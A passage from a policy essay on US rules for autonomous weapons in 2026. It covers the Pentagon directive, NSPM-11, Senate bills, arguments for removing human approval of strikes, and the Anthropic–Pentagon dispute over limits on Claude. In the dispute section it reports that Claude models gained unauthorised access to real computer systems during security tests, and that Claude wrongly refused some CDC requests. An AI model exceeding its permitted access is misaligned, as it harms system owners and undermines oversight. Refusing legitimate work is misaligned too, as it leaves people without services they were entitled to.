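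It is unclear whether any weapon of this kind has passed. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the American military doesn't currently authorise offensive, fully autonomous weapons, but adds that the Pentagon has never directly said so. The directive allows such weapons to be approved, so its wording can't show whether any already have been.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. The White House wants the new version to ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The update also has to fit the memorandum's broader policy that agencies should remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and make sure military AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

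Those aims may conflict in the case of the loitering munition. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". If the Pentagon applied that definition strictly to weapons, a munition that flies out of radio range might not count as controllable, although the current directive allows it. If officials gave priority to removing barriers, they could shorten the senior review or exempt more weapons from it. The memorandum doesn't mention "appropriate levels of human judgment", so it doesn't require the Pentagon to keep or delete the phrase.

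This view does settle who is supposed to answer for the results. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* points out that accountability for military AI stays within the chain of command rather than going to an external regulator.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. An unpublished one may exist, since the Pentagon also kept its new targeting doctrine from the public in April. Until a new text appears, the 2023 version is the best public guide to American policy.

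### What Congress may write into law

A secretary of defense can revise a directive without a vote, which is one reason some lawmakers want a statute. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, questioned the order to rewrite the directive, and several other Democrats introduced bills on military AI around the same time.

The Senate Armed Services Committee put its own rules into the defence bill for 2027, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. Under its text, the armed forces would have to:

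- let operators supervise these systems, and intervene or end an attack
- include fail-safes that allow people to take manual control
- give the people in charge enough data to monitor the system
- keep records of the data and logic behind target selection
- report failures, unintended behaviour and near misses to a central repository

The records and incident reports would add most to the current directive, which already requires the Pentagon to test and monitor weapons. With them, a commander or investigator could find out why the munition chose one vehicle over another. If the same error happened in three brigades, somebody could notice the pattern before a fourth used the weapon.

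The committee largely followed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a U.S. Senate bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The bill would make "continuous and rigorous human oversight" official policy and require personnel to consistently monitor AI-enabled autonomous weapons in use. That could rule out the loitering munition once it lost its link. However, the bill allows an exception for a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the secretary finds it safer and more reliable for its purpose than the supervised alternatives. The secretary must also notify the congressional defence committees, any of which has 30 days to object.

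This is a sensible way to handle a hard case because it makes the Pentagon compare the unsupervised weapon with the supervised one and gives someone outside the Pentagon a veto. A weapon covered by the exception would be exempt from the bill's review and monitoring requirements, but not from its separate ban on lethal force without appropriate human judgment.

Coons and Reed also tried to define the levels of judgment, but their levels describe how dangerous a weapon is. A level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to life if it fails, and a level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high risk. The bill doesn't explain what a person must do for a level 2 weapon that they needn't do for a level 1 weapon, and the same review applies to both.

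The Senate bill described in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) is weaker than the headline suggests. It would ban lethal force by autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", so its strictness would depend on how the Pentagon interprets "appropriate". The committee also adopted a phrase from Senator Mark Kelly's Senate bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), which calls for commanders and operators to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility". That would make it harder for officers to blame the software, but it wouldn't specify how much of the decision they may leave to the software.

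The House committee passed its version, which includes its rules for software that proposes targets, on 4 June, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. A separate July proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), would put any use of force involving autonomous or AI-enabled weapons under "human command responsibility", which is close to the Australian researchers' idea of command. It would also have the Pentagon identify the people responsible for authorising that force.

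The Senate committee sent its bill to the full chamber on 15 June as *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), with one section on autonomous weapons policy and another on human oversight of the use of force. It does not seem to have become law by the beginning of December. The bill would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, but on 30 November the Pentagon was still planning for Congress not to act on such a command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of that date in which officials wrote that the secretary could delegate existing authorities if legislation didn't arrive. Congress usually completes its defence bill in December, after the two chambers settle their differences, so the rules on autonomous weapons could still change or disappear.

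### Nuclear launch

The Senate committee's bill would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought a similar ban in 2023. The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the same principle for the United States and China in November 2024.

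A flat rule is easier to defend for nuclear weapons than for other weapons. In the United States, the decision belongs to one person, the president, and a mistake could kill millions of people. A ship's gun may need to fire at incoming missiles hundreds of times a day, but no commander needs to launch nuclear weapons that often. The best argument for automation is that an enemy's first strike might kill the leaders who would order a reply. The Soviet Union built Perimeter for that situation, but by most accounts even this system left the final step to officers in a bunker.

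The rule only governs who decides, though, so it does little to protect the president from bad information. A president could make the decision personally after one AI system had reported an incoming attack and another had ranked the targets. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 2 June that would also have banned AI from the targeting of nuclear weapons, but the Arms Control Association notes that the committee left that ban out.

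### How far "appropriate" can stretch

Critics of the American position say that the Pentagon can call almost any practice appropriate. Defenders reply that no single level of judgment suits every weapon. A ship's gun would be useless against a salvo of missiles if every shot needed approval, but weekly approval would be reckless for a munition that searches for vehicles near a town.

Under the directive, the Pentagon can't field a weapon that behaves unpredictably in tests, that operators don't understand, or that strays beyond the area its commander intended, unless somebody grants a waiver. These requirements are useful because many accidents with automated weapons have involved poor training or confusing displays. But they mostly concern how well people prepare a weapon, and the critics are right that they hardly limit how much of the decision people may hand over once they have prepared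 it well.

The reply is a good argument against a single rule for all weapons, but not against separate rules for different kinds of weapons. The Pentagon already sorts weapons by whether they defend or attack, whether they target people or equipment, and whether an operator supervises them. It could set a maximum search time or a supervision requirement for each category and let senior officials approve exceptions. The proposed nuclear rule shows that lawmakers are willing to specify the level of human judgment required for at least one kind of weapon.

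A vague standard can still guide conduct. The law of war forbids "excessive" civilian harm, and civil courts ask whether people took "reasonable" care. "Reasonable" has become fairly predictable because judges outside the dispute apply it and publish their decisions, so people can see what counted as careless. But in the senior review, officials of the department that wants the weapon decide what is appropriate, and the public doesn't see their decisions.

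Target-selection records, a repository of incidents and independent tests would give Congress evidence to compare with the Pentagon's assurances. The Senate committee would assign the tests to the Pentagon's office for operational testing. This year's Pentagon budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

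## The view that waiting for a person costs battles and lives

Rules that keep a person in the targeting cycle take time and staff to follow. Some Ukrainian drone makers, American defence officials and analysts think this burden is becoming too great, and that machines should finish at least some attacks alone. Michael Carey, who runs the American Society for AI, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026) that the requirement for a person to approve every lethal engagement is "effectively dead".

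People who hold this view argue from numbers, cost, competition and restraint. These are all good reasons to buy drones and software, but they justify removing human approval only under further conditions, because software can fly a drone, navigate and recognise targets while a person still approves each strike.

### Too many drones for the people available

In the CSIS analysis, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that drones matter most in large numbers, and that a force can't direct large numbers if each drone needs its own pilot and crew. "Software is the only way out," they write. They expect software eventually to make decisions throughout the targeting cycle, from detection to the choice of weapon. Ukraine is short of soldiers and has already started having some pilots fly several drones at once. Mukhina (2026) reports in *One pilot, five bombers* that one operator in Lasar's Group,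 a Ukrainian drone unit, can run five bombers simultaneously.

But flying a drone takes much more of a person's time than approving its target. As an invented example, suppose a force has 1,000 drones in the air, each drone finds three possible targets an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to review one. That makes 3,000 reviews an hour, which 25 people could handle. Software that flies the drones would free almost 1,000 pilots, and removing human approval as well would free 25 more people.

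The average doesn't account for targets that appear all at once or only briefly. If half of those targets appear in the same five minutes, the force needs 150 reviewers for those minutes. If a target is exposed for only ten seconds and each review takes 30, adding reviewers won't help. So the argument from numbers justifies removing approval where targets come and go faster than a person can judge them, and where missing them does more harm than the mistakes a reviewer would have caught. Missiles closing on a ship meet both conditions, while trucks on a supply road mostly don't.

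Carey's case in the Lieber Institute article is broader. Approval requires a working link, time to decide and an operator with attention to spare, and Carey argues that the war in Ukraine has undermined all three. Carey describes an operator who approves a machine's targets in seconds as "laundering the machine's judgment through a human signature". The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* describes the same problem, in which safeguards exist in name only once there are more targets than any operator can review.

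Carey proposes that before launch, commanders divide a map of the battlefield into cells and give each one a risk rating, a time window and a limit on autonomy. Each type of drone would carry a certified rating for how well it performs a given task. A suitably rated drone could attack a permitted class of target on its own in a cell with no civilians or friendly troops. Near a hospital, it would need a higher rating or a person's approval. The drone would switch modes using its own clock and navigation, without a communications link, and would drop to its most restrictive mode once the time window closed. Investigators could later ask who rated the cell and whether they rated it correctly.

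This is a serious proposal, and it is closer to the ICRC's limits on time and area than "effectively dead" suggests. But the map, like any judgment made before launch, can go out of date, for instance when a family walks home through a supposedly empty cell. Carey also concedes that operators can still approve attacks in quieter sectors and over fibre-optic cable, which the enemy can't jam. A force could require approval where the link works and use the map where it doesn't.

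### What it costs to lose a crew

CSIS uses a rescue to illustrate the burden of crewed aircraft. On 2 April 2026, the United States lost an F-15E fighter over Iran, and the operation to recover its two crew members involved 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel. Bondar and Mande conclude that it makes "both economic and moral sense" to send robots to the front line and move people back, with people first working from remote-control stations and eventually moving from in the loop to on the loop. According to The Cipher Brief, some proponents go further and say that governments are obliged to use any technology that can remove soldiers from danger.

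The rescue is a strong argument against putting people in the aircraft, but it has little to do with human approval of strikes. With a remotely piloted aircraft, there would have been nobody to rescue, and the pilot could still have approved every strike from another continent.

Removing approval would save crews only if approving puts them in danger, as it sometimes does for pilots of small drones. These pilots often work near the front, where an enemy can trace their radio signals, and Russia has units that hunt them. A pilot who could launch a drone and leave at once would be safer. But somebody still has to carry the drone forward and launch it, and terminal guidance already lets the pilot stop transmitting once the drone has a target. That can happen fairly early, since onboard recognition can lock on from up to two kilometres away, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current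 Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Full autonomy would add safety between launch and lock-on. Moving the pilot back and connecting them through a relay or a cable would also provide some of that safety.

### An enemy that accepts more autonomy

Bondar and Mande write that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture". They argue that Russia already fields fully autonomous systems in Ukraine and learns from every engagement, and that the United States can't match this by deliberating, though CSIS itself says these systems still fall short of true end-to-end autonomy. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Ukrainian defence ministry's AI centre, warns that democracies that don't invest in military AI risk losing the ability to defend themselves (Euromaidan Press, *AI makes it possible to automate parts of kill chain*, 2026). Owen West, then the Pentagon's senior adviser on small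 drones, told senators in March that "our major risk here is risk aversion" (Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base*, 2026).

The idea is that combat produces data, engineers use the data to improve the software, and better software wins more fights. In *Ukraine's defense AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (Hunder, 2026), the official predicts that the advantage will go to the system that has more data, understands it better and "proposes solutions". A system can do all this while a person approves its proposals.

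This argument counts against human approval only if the extra learning comes from removing the person. Often the person adds to the learning, because each time an operator accepts or rejects a proposed target, engineers get a labelled example for retraining the software. A drone that is out of contact sends back nothing. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone engineer, has described ten quadcopters that flew at Russian positions near Bakhmut about two years ago with no link to an operator. He said of the drone, "Everything it sees will be killed." His side had to fly other drones over the area to learn that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* calls his account the only evidence so far that weapons of this kind have killed soldiers.

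Some skills, such as searching without a link, need practice without one. Engineers can get much of that practice on a test range, where Bondar and Mande want the United States to start. In combat, engineers can also let the software choose a target without the power to fire, and compare its choice with the operator's.

Slow purchasing may hold American forces back more than human approval does. Senator Jeanne Shaheen complained to the Senate Armed Services Committee that Ukraine changes its drones every two weeks, while the Pentagon's programme runs a competition every six months. Travis Metz, who managed the programme, replied that the software changes faster than the hardware, and that some models are retrained nightly or weekly.

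"The enemy will do it" is a weak reason by itself for letting weapons attack without waiting for a person. It doesn't show that the weapons work, and a drone gives no advantage if it attacks decoys or its own side's trucks. An enemy's disregard for civilians also doesn't release anyone else from the law that protects them. The argument is stronger for close-in defence, but the Pentagon's directive already allows automatic guns for that. The argument doesn't justify sending drones to hunt for people.

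Ukraine can argue with more justification than most countries that its survival is at stake. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh who considers the human in the loop an illusion, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". Yet the Ukrainian defence ministry's current rules prohibit fully autonomous operation and require a person to verify the target. Robert Brovdi, the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, calls autonomous drones the "plague of the third millennium" in 24 Канал's *Автономність без контролю* (2026) and warns that people are gradually losing control of AI in war. The rules may not last, and McAuliffe (2026) worries in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* that battlefield incentives will push human targeting aside completely.

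### Escalation by mistake

Speed is most useful once a war has started, but in a crisis it can start one. Suppose two navies have autonomous patrol boats in a disputed strait, and one boat mistakes a flare for an attack and fires. The other side's boats fire back within seconds, starting a battle that neither government ordered. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, from the American research institute RAND, describes a 2020 wargame in which the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. One game with imagined forces can't show how often this would happen, but the mechanism is plausible, and requiring a person's approval before firing would interrupt it.

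Senator Jack Reed warned at the March hearing that large numbers of autonomous systems increase the chance of miscalculation. Metz told the Senate Armed Services Committee that operators are "on the loop on this 100 percent of the time". Later in the same hearing, he said that the next competition would test drones with their communications jammed. An operator can't stop a drone that has lost its link, so operators can't be on the loop 100 percent of the time unless those drones break off when the link fails.

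### Machines without fear or anger

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, answered the moral objection in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) by arguing that soldiers behave badly enough in battle that machines might eventually do better. He cited a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq. About a tenth reported mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and fewer than half said they would report a comrade for unethical behaviour.

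A robot doesn't panic, tire or act out of revenge. It also has no life to protect, so it can hold fire until there is clear evidence of a threat, while a frightened soldier at a checkpoint may shoot first.

Arkin designed a program, which he called an ethical governor, to enforce this restraint. It sits between the software that proposes an attack and the trigger. The governor compares each proposal with prohibitions drawn from the law of war and the mission's rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if it would violate any. The mission's orders must also require the attack. The governor then estimates the civilian harm from the available weapons and firing positions, and blocks the attack if every option would cause too much.

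Arkin presented the machine's superiority as a hypothesis. He wanted robots to work beside soldiers on narrow tasks, and he later supported a moratorium until the robots could meet the standard.

Remote control already provides part of the benefit he described. A pilot in a basement ten kilometres away has less reason to shoot in self-defence than a soldier in a trench, though the pilot can still be tired or vengeful. A machine lacks the mercy that sometimes leads soldiers to refuse an unlawful order, and whoever controls the governor can delete a prohibition. The governor's checks also all depend on recognising who is a civilian.

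Even if the governor worked well on those points, it wouldn't follow that the person should be removed, because a force could require both to approve any attack. Suppose the governor wrongly passes 2 in 100 unlawful attacks and a human reviewer passes 10 in 100. If their errors are independent, both will pass only 2 in 1,000. Their errors probably aren't independent, since both may be looking at the same blurred picture, and in the worst case the reviewer catches none of the unlawful attacks the governor passes. But a reviewer who can only block attacks doesn't directly add unlawful ones.

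The reviewer does prevent the force from making some lawful attacks. To justify removing the reviewer on grounds of restraint, Arkin's supporters would have to show that preventing these attacks causes more harm than the reviewer averts, for instance if troops who can't get a precise strike in time call in artillery. That could happen, but it is a much more specific claim than that robots don't get angry. Arkin's argument is a much stronger case for letting machines veto human decisions to attack than for removing human review of the machines' decisions.

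Showing that a machine attacks unlawfully less often than soldiers do would also take a great deal of testing. If soldiers made an unlawful attack once in 1,000 engagements, the machine would have to go through about 3,000 test engagements without an unlawful attack before testers could say with 95 percent confidence that its rate was lower. That finding would apply only to conditions like those in the test.

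### How far the Pentagon has acted

The Pentagon has accepted the arguments about numbers, cost and learning speed, at least in its plans. In late 2025 it created the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to find, test and connect uncrewed weapons. The group absorbed Replicator, an earlier programme to buy thousands of cheap drones. For the 2027 financial year, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for the group, about 240 times its 2026 funding of $225.9 million, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). The money would pay for research and development, which can include buying drones in modest batches. Officials also mentioned "orchestration" tools, which are software for coordinating many machines.

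Only $1 billion of the request is in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority. The House Appropriations Committee's *FY27 Defense Subcommittee Bill Summary* lists $1 billion for the group, which would still be more than four times its 2026 budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* criticises the Pentagon for moving core priorities into one-time funding, and notes that the department had committed only half of its previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it.

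On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. He said that Ukraine's lesson was the need for a system built to adapt, and not the merit of any one drone, as Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported. The command is to have some of the powers of a military service and to combine buying equipment with using it. Each service will add a component command of its own, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*. (US Southern Command, which covers Latin America, set up a separate body with the same name in April.)

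A planning team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Its memo of 30 November, which Vincent obtained, sets these deadlines:

- 4 December 2026: send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics
- 31 December 2026: confer with Congress about the command's powers
- 7 January 2027: nominate a commander
- 1 October 2027: reach initial operational capability

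The start-up money is also supposed to come from a reconciliation bill. *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported in October that the bill's passage was in doubt.

The memo describes the command's mission as building and sustaining large, affordable uncrewed forces, and "winning the cost exchange". That wording doesn't specify who approves a strike. Unless the Pentagon changes Directive 3000.09, the new commander will need the same senior reviews as anyone else before fielding a munition that chooses which vehicles to attack.

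## The view that present AI is too unreliable for final authority

Some people would eventually let a weapon choose its own targets but think today's AI makes too many mistakes for that. The best-known holder of this view is Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. In early 2026 it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, and the government responded by trying to drive the company out of federal and defence work.

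### An objection to today's technology

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models, aren't yet reliable enough to run them. He also said that such weapons couldn't match the judgment of trained troops without oversight and safeguards that don't exist today. Amodei had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable, but it hadn't accepted.

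Amodei's argument against a drone that hunts soldiers along a trench depends on how often it would attack a medic or a man who was surrendering. Someone who objects on grounds of dignity would oppose the drone even if it never made a mistake. Anthropic objected only to removing the human decision. Its terms let the military use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, and Maven reportedly ran Claude during the Iran war.

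The argument applies most directly to large language models. They learn from huge amounts of text and can attempt almost any task, so it is hard to list the ways they might fail. A Harpy only homes in on radar signals, so someone could trust it and still refuse to let Claude choose targets.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, sided with Anthropic on this point in February, calling its limits reasonable and saying that large language models weren't ready for fully autonomous weapons. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The brief is weaker evidence of agreement, since its signers could oppose punishing the company without sharing its doubts about the technology.

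### What would change their minds

Amodei did not specify in his statement what error rate he would accept. By his reasoning, testers would have to show that a model distinguishes lawful from unlawful targets at least as well as trained troops do, and that commanders can foresee how it will fail. The Arms Control Association described operational tests in the Senate committee's defence bill that could provide some of that evidence.

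This evidence would be hard to keep up to date. Engineers can't patch Claude like ordinary software, so they train a new model to replace the old one. Testers may then have to repeat much of their work, including the thousands of engagements needed to show a low error rate.

Some evidence since February supports Anthropic's caution. On 30 July the company reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that everything was simulated, and Anthropic later found that the models had discounted signs that the systems were real. A model that can mistake a real system for a simulated one is poorly suited to deciding when to fire.

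Better test results might not remove all of Anthropic's objections. In a January essay, Amodei argued for firm limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". Perfectly reliable drones could make that danger worse, because they would carry out even a ruler's unlawful orders. Anthropic's other limit, on mass surveillance of Americans, was based mostly on principle from the start. Amodei called such surveillance incompatible with democratic values and said that the law hadn't caught up with what AI makes possible.

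### The dispute over "any lawful use"

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for military work already prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits as a condition of adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform.

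On 9 January 2026, Hegseth instructed the department to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. A supplier that accepts these terms can't forbid lawful uses, so the Pentagon could put the supplier's model into a munition that selects its own targets, provided the munition passed the senior review.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called its concerns understandable but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to give way. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without limits. Amodei pointed out that the first threat treated Claude as a danger and the second as essential.

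Anthropic refused on 26 February. It said that the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses, as Fortune (2026) reported. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

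He signed the formal designation on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed him that "we are very close here". The Pentagon's chief information officer nevertheless gave the department 180 days to remove Claude from its systems.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued separately in California and Washington on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different procurement laws. The law at issue in California concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system.

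Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising the government, denied the company a fair chance to respond, and produced no evidence that it would sabotage its models. She set aside the designation under that law and Hegseth's order to contractors. She also noted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

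The Washington case concerned a broader 2018 law that covers manipulation by "any person". The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case, then upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have noble intentions but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was aimed at subversion and deception and didn't cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions on its product.

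The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar its use in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). It doesn't revive Hegseth's wider ban on doing business with Anthropic.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse judged a rehearing likely (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Neither court has ruled on whether Claude is fit to choose targets.

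### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The wording OpenAI published allows all lawful uses but bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. This limit may exclude very little, because the Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate" human judgment.

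OpenAI replied to such criticism that its agreement refers to the rules as they stood at signing, and that its models would run only in the cloud. Running in the cloud keeps the models out of the weapons themselves, but software in a data centre can still assign targets to drones. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei described the agreement's "safety layer" as "safety theater". Techdirt reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they "don't get to weigh in" on whether particular military operations were good or bad.

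Elon Musk's xAI accepted "all lawful use" for classified work a few days before Anthropic's deadline. Google reportedly agreed to similar terms in April, although more than 100 of its workers had asked for limits like Anthropic's, as Fortune noted.

### Why the Pentagon objects to suppliers' limits

The Pentagon holds that elected leaders and military commanders should set the limits on weapons. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but the public has no such power over a company's terms of service. If five suppliers each wrote their own limits, an officer would need to know which model ran in which tool and what its maker had forbidden. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

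Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time for an exception to one of their limits. If they did propose that, it was a bad arrangement, because a commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer the phone.

The Pentagon also argues that a supplier might withdraw or alter a system in wartime. Michael became more worried after an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to press reports that Anthropic gave the court, the operation was the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

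Michael at first warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off in the middle of an operation. The evidence in California showed that once the Pentagon has a model, Anthropic can't shut it down, alter it or see what personnel ask it. The government then shifted to a better argument, about future versions. A supplier trains each new model and could train it to refuse certain military tasks. The appeals court agreed that the Pentagon can't rely on models that stay "trapped in amber".

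Refusals can also happen without bad intentions. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. If a similar refusal happened during an air raid, people could die.

The Pentagon therefore has good reason to test each new version, keep the old one available and have a second supplier ready. It could also reasonably have stopped buying from Anthropic, which had offered to help with the handover. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defended the designation but agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. None of these concerns required Hegseth to stop defence contractors from using Claude for work unrelated to the military.

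### The terms for suppliers in NSPM-11

The June memorandum applied the Pentagon's concerns to every AI supplier in national security. One clause forbids any ability, whether a company's or an adversary's, to disable, change, degrade or "prevent use of" a system on which forces depend. It applies regardless of the company's intentions.

The White House requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to terminate the contracts of companies that repeatedly act against these policies, including companies that work only as subcontractors. An agency can terminate "for convenience", which requires no fault by the company, or "for default", which treats the company as having broken the contract and can leave it liable for the cost of a replacement.

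Agency heads can grant waivers of up to a year for important missions, but must notify two presidential assistants of each waiver within 30 days. Breaking Defense noted that a waiver could cover Claude Mythos, an advanced Anthropic model that the National Security Agency was already using.

Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, read the memorandum as ordering agencies to end contracts with companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text doesn't quite say that, and the phrase "any lawful use" doesn't appear in it. Anthropic's limits for the Pentagon were contractual, and it had no technical means of enforcing them, so it could argue that it lacked the capability to prevent any use. The government could answer that a contractual right to forbid a use is itself such a capability. The Council on Foreign Relations says that the clause settles who controls a deployed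 system but not what the system may lawfully do.

The clause also leaves the Pentagon dependent on suppliers for upkeep. A contract can stop a supplier from switching off a model the Pentagon already has, but without a further agreement no supplier has to train the next one. The memorandum's remedies are to bring in models from several suppliers quickly and to let agencies adapt open-source models or build their own. A force with its own copy of a model can keep running it after the supplier leaves, but it will need engineers to maintain and retrain it.

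### Whether the models are ready, and who decides

The two sides disagree less about reliability than their dispute suggests. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas called Claude "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". They offered this as a reason to let the Pentagon exclude Claude, but the government had conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. If unpredictability justifies excluding Claude from the Pentagon, it is at least as good a reason to stop Claude's replacements from choosing targets.

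Someone could accept that present AI is too unreliable for final authority and still want the Pentagon or Congress to make the rule, or think a model was ready and still defend its maker's right not to sell it for weapons. Anthropic's refusal determined only what Anthropic would supply, since the Pentagon could buy from companies with fewer limits. Hegseth's "any lawful use" policy prevents suppliers from setting the limits, but it is not evidence that any model is reliable enough.

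Neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon can judge Claude's reliability well alone. Anthropic knows how it trained the model and where the model tends to fail, while the Pentagon knows the conditions in which troops would use it and already evaluates each new version. A supplier may also exaggerate a danger to protect its reputation, and an armed force may play one down because it wants the weapon. Tests by an office independent of both the supplier and the officers buying the weapon would be a better basis for the decision, and would apply to every company's model, including those whose makers never asked for limits.

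## How target recognition fails in unfamiliar conditions

Anthropic's doubts were about large general-purpose models, but the drones at the front mostly carry far smaller vision models, which find and label vehicles and people in camera images. According to CSIS, Ukrainian companies prefer to train small models on small datasets because these models run on cheap chips and engineers can update them quickly. Such models can do very well on images like those they were trained on but badly on others, a weakness engineers call brittleness.

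### How a model learns to label a vehicle

Engineers train a target-recognition program on images in which people have drawn a box around each vehicle and typed its name. One Maven algorithm might need 10,000 of these images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven. For each image, the program computes a label, compares it with the correct one and adjusts millions of internal numbers to make the error slightly smaller. After enough rounds, it can label new images, provided they resemble the ones it was trained on.

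Training keeps whatever helps to predict the label. A gun barrel helps, but so does yellow sand if most of the tanks in the training images stood in a desert. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) calls such cues visual shortcuts, which work on the training images and fail elsewhere. Engineers often can't tell in advance which shortcuts a model relies on, because its internal numbers don't correspond to clear concepts such as "barrel" or "sand".

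A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it processes in use. Snow, dusk, a new camera, a steeper viewing angle or a different colour of soil can cause one.

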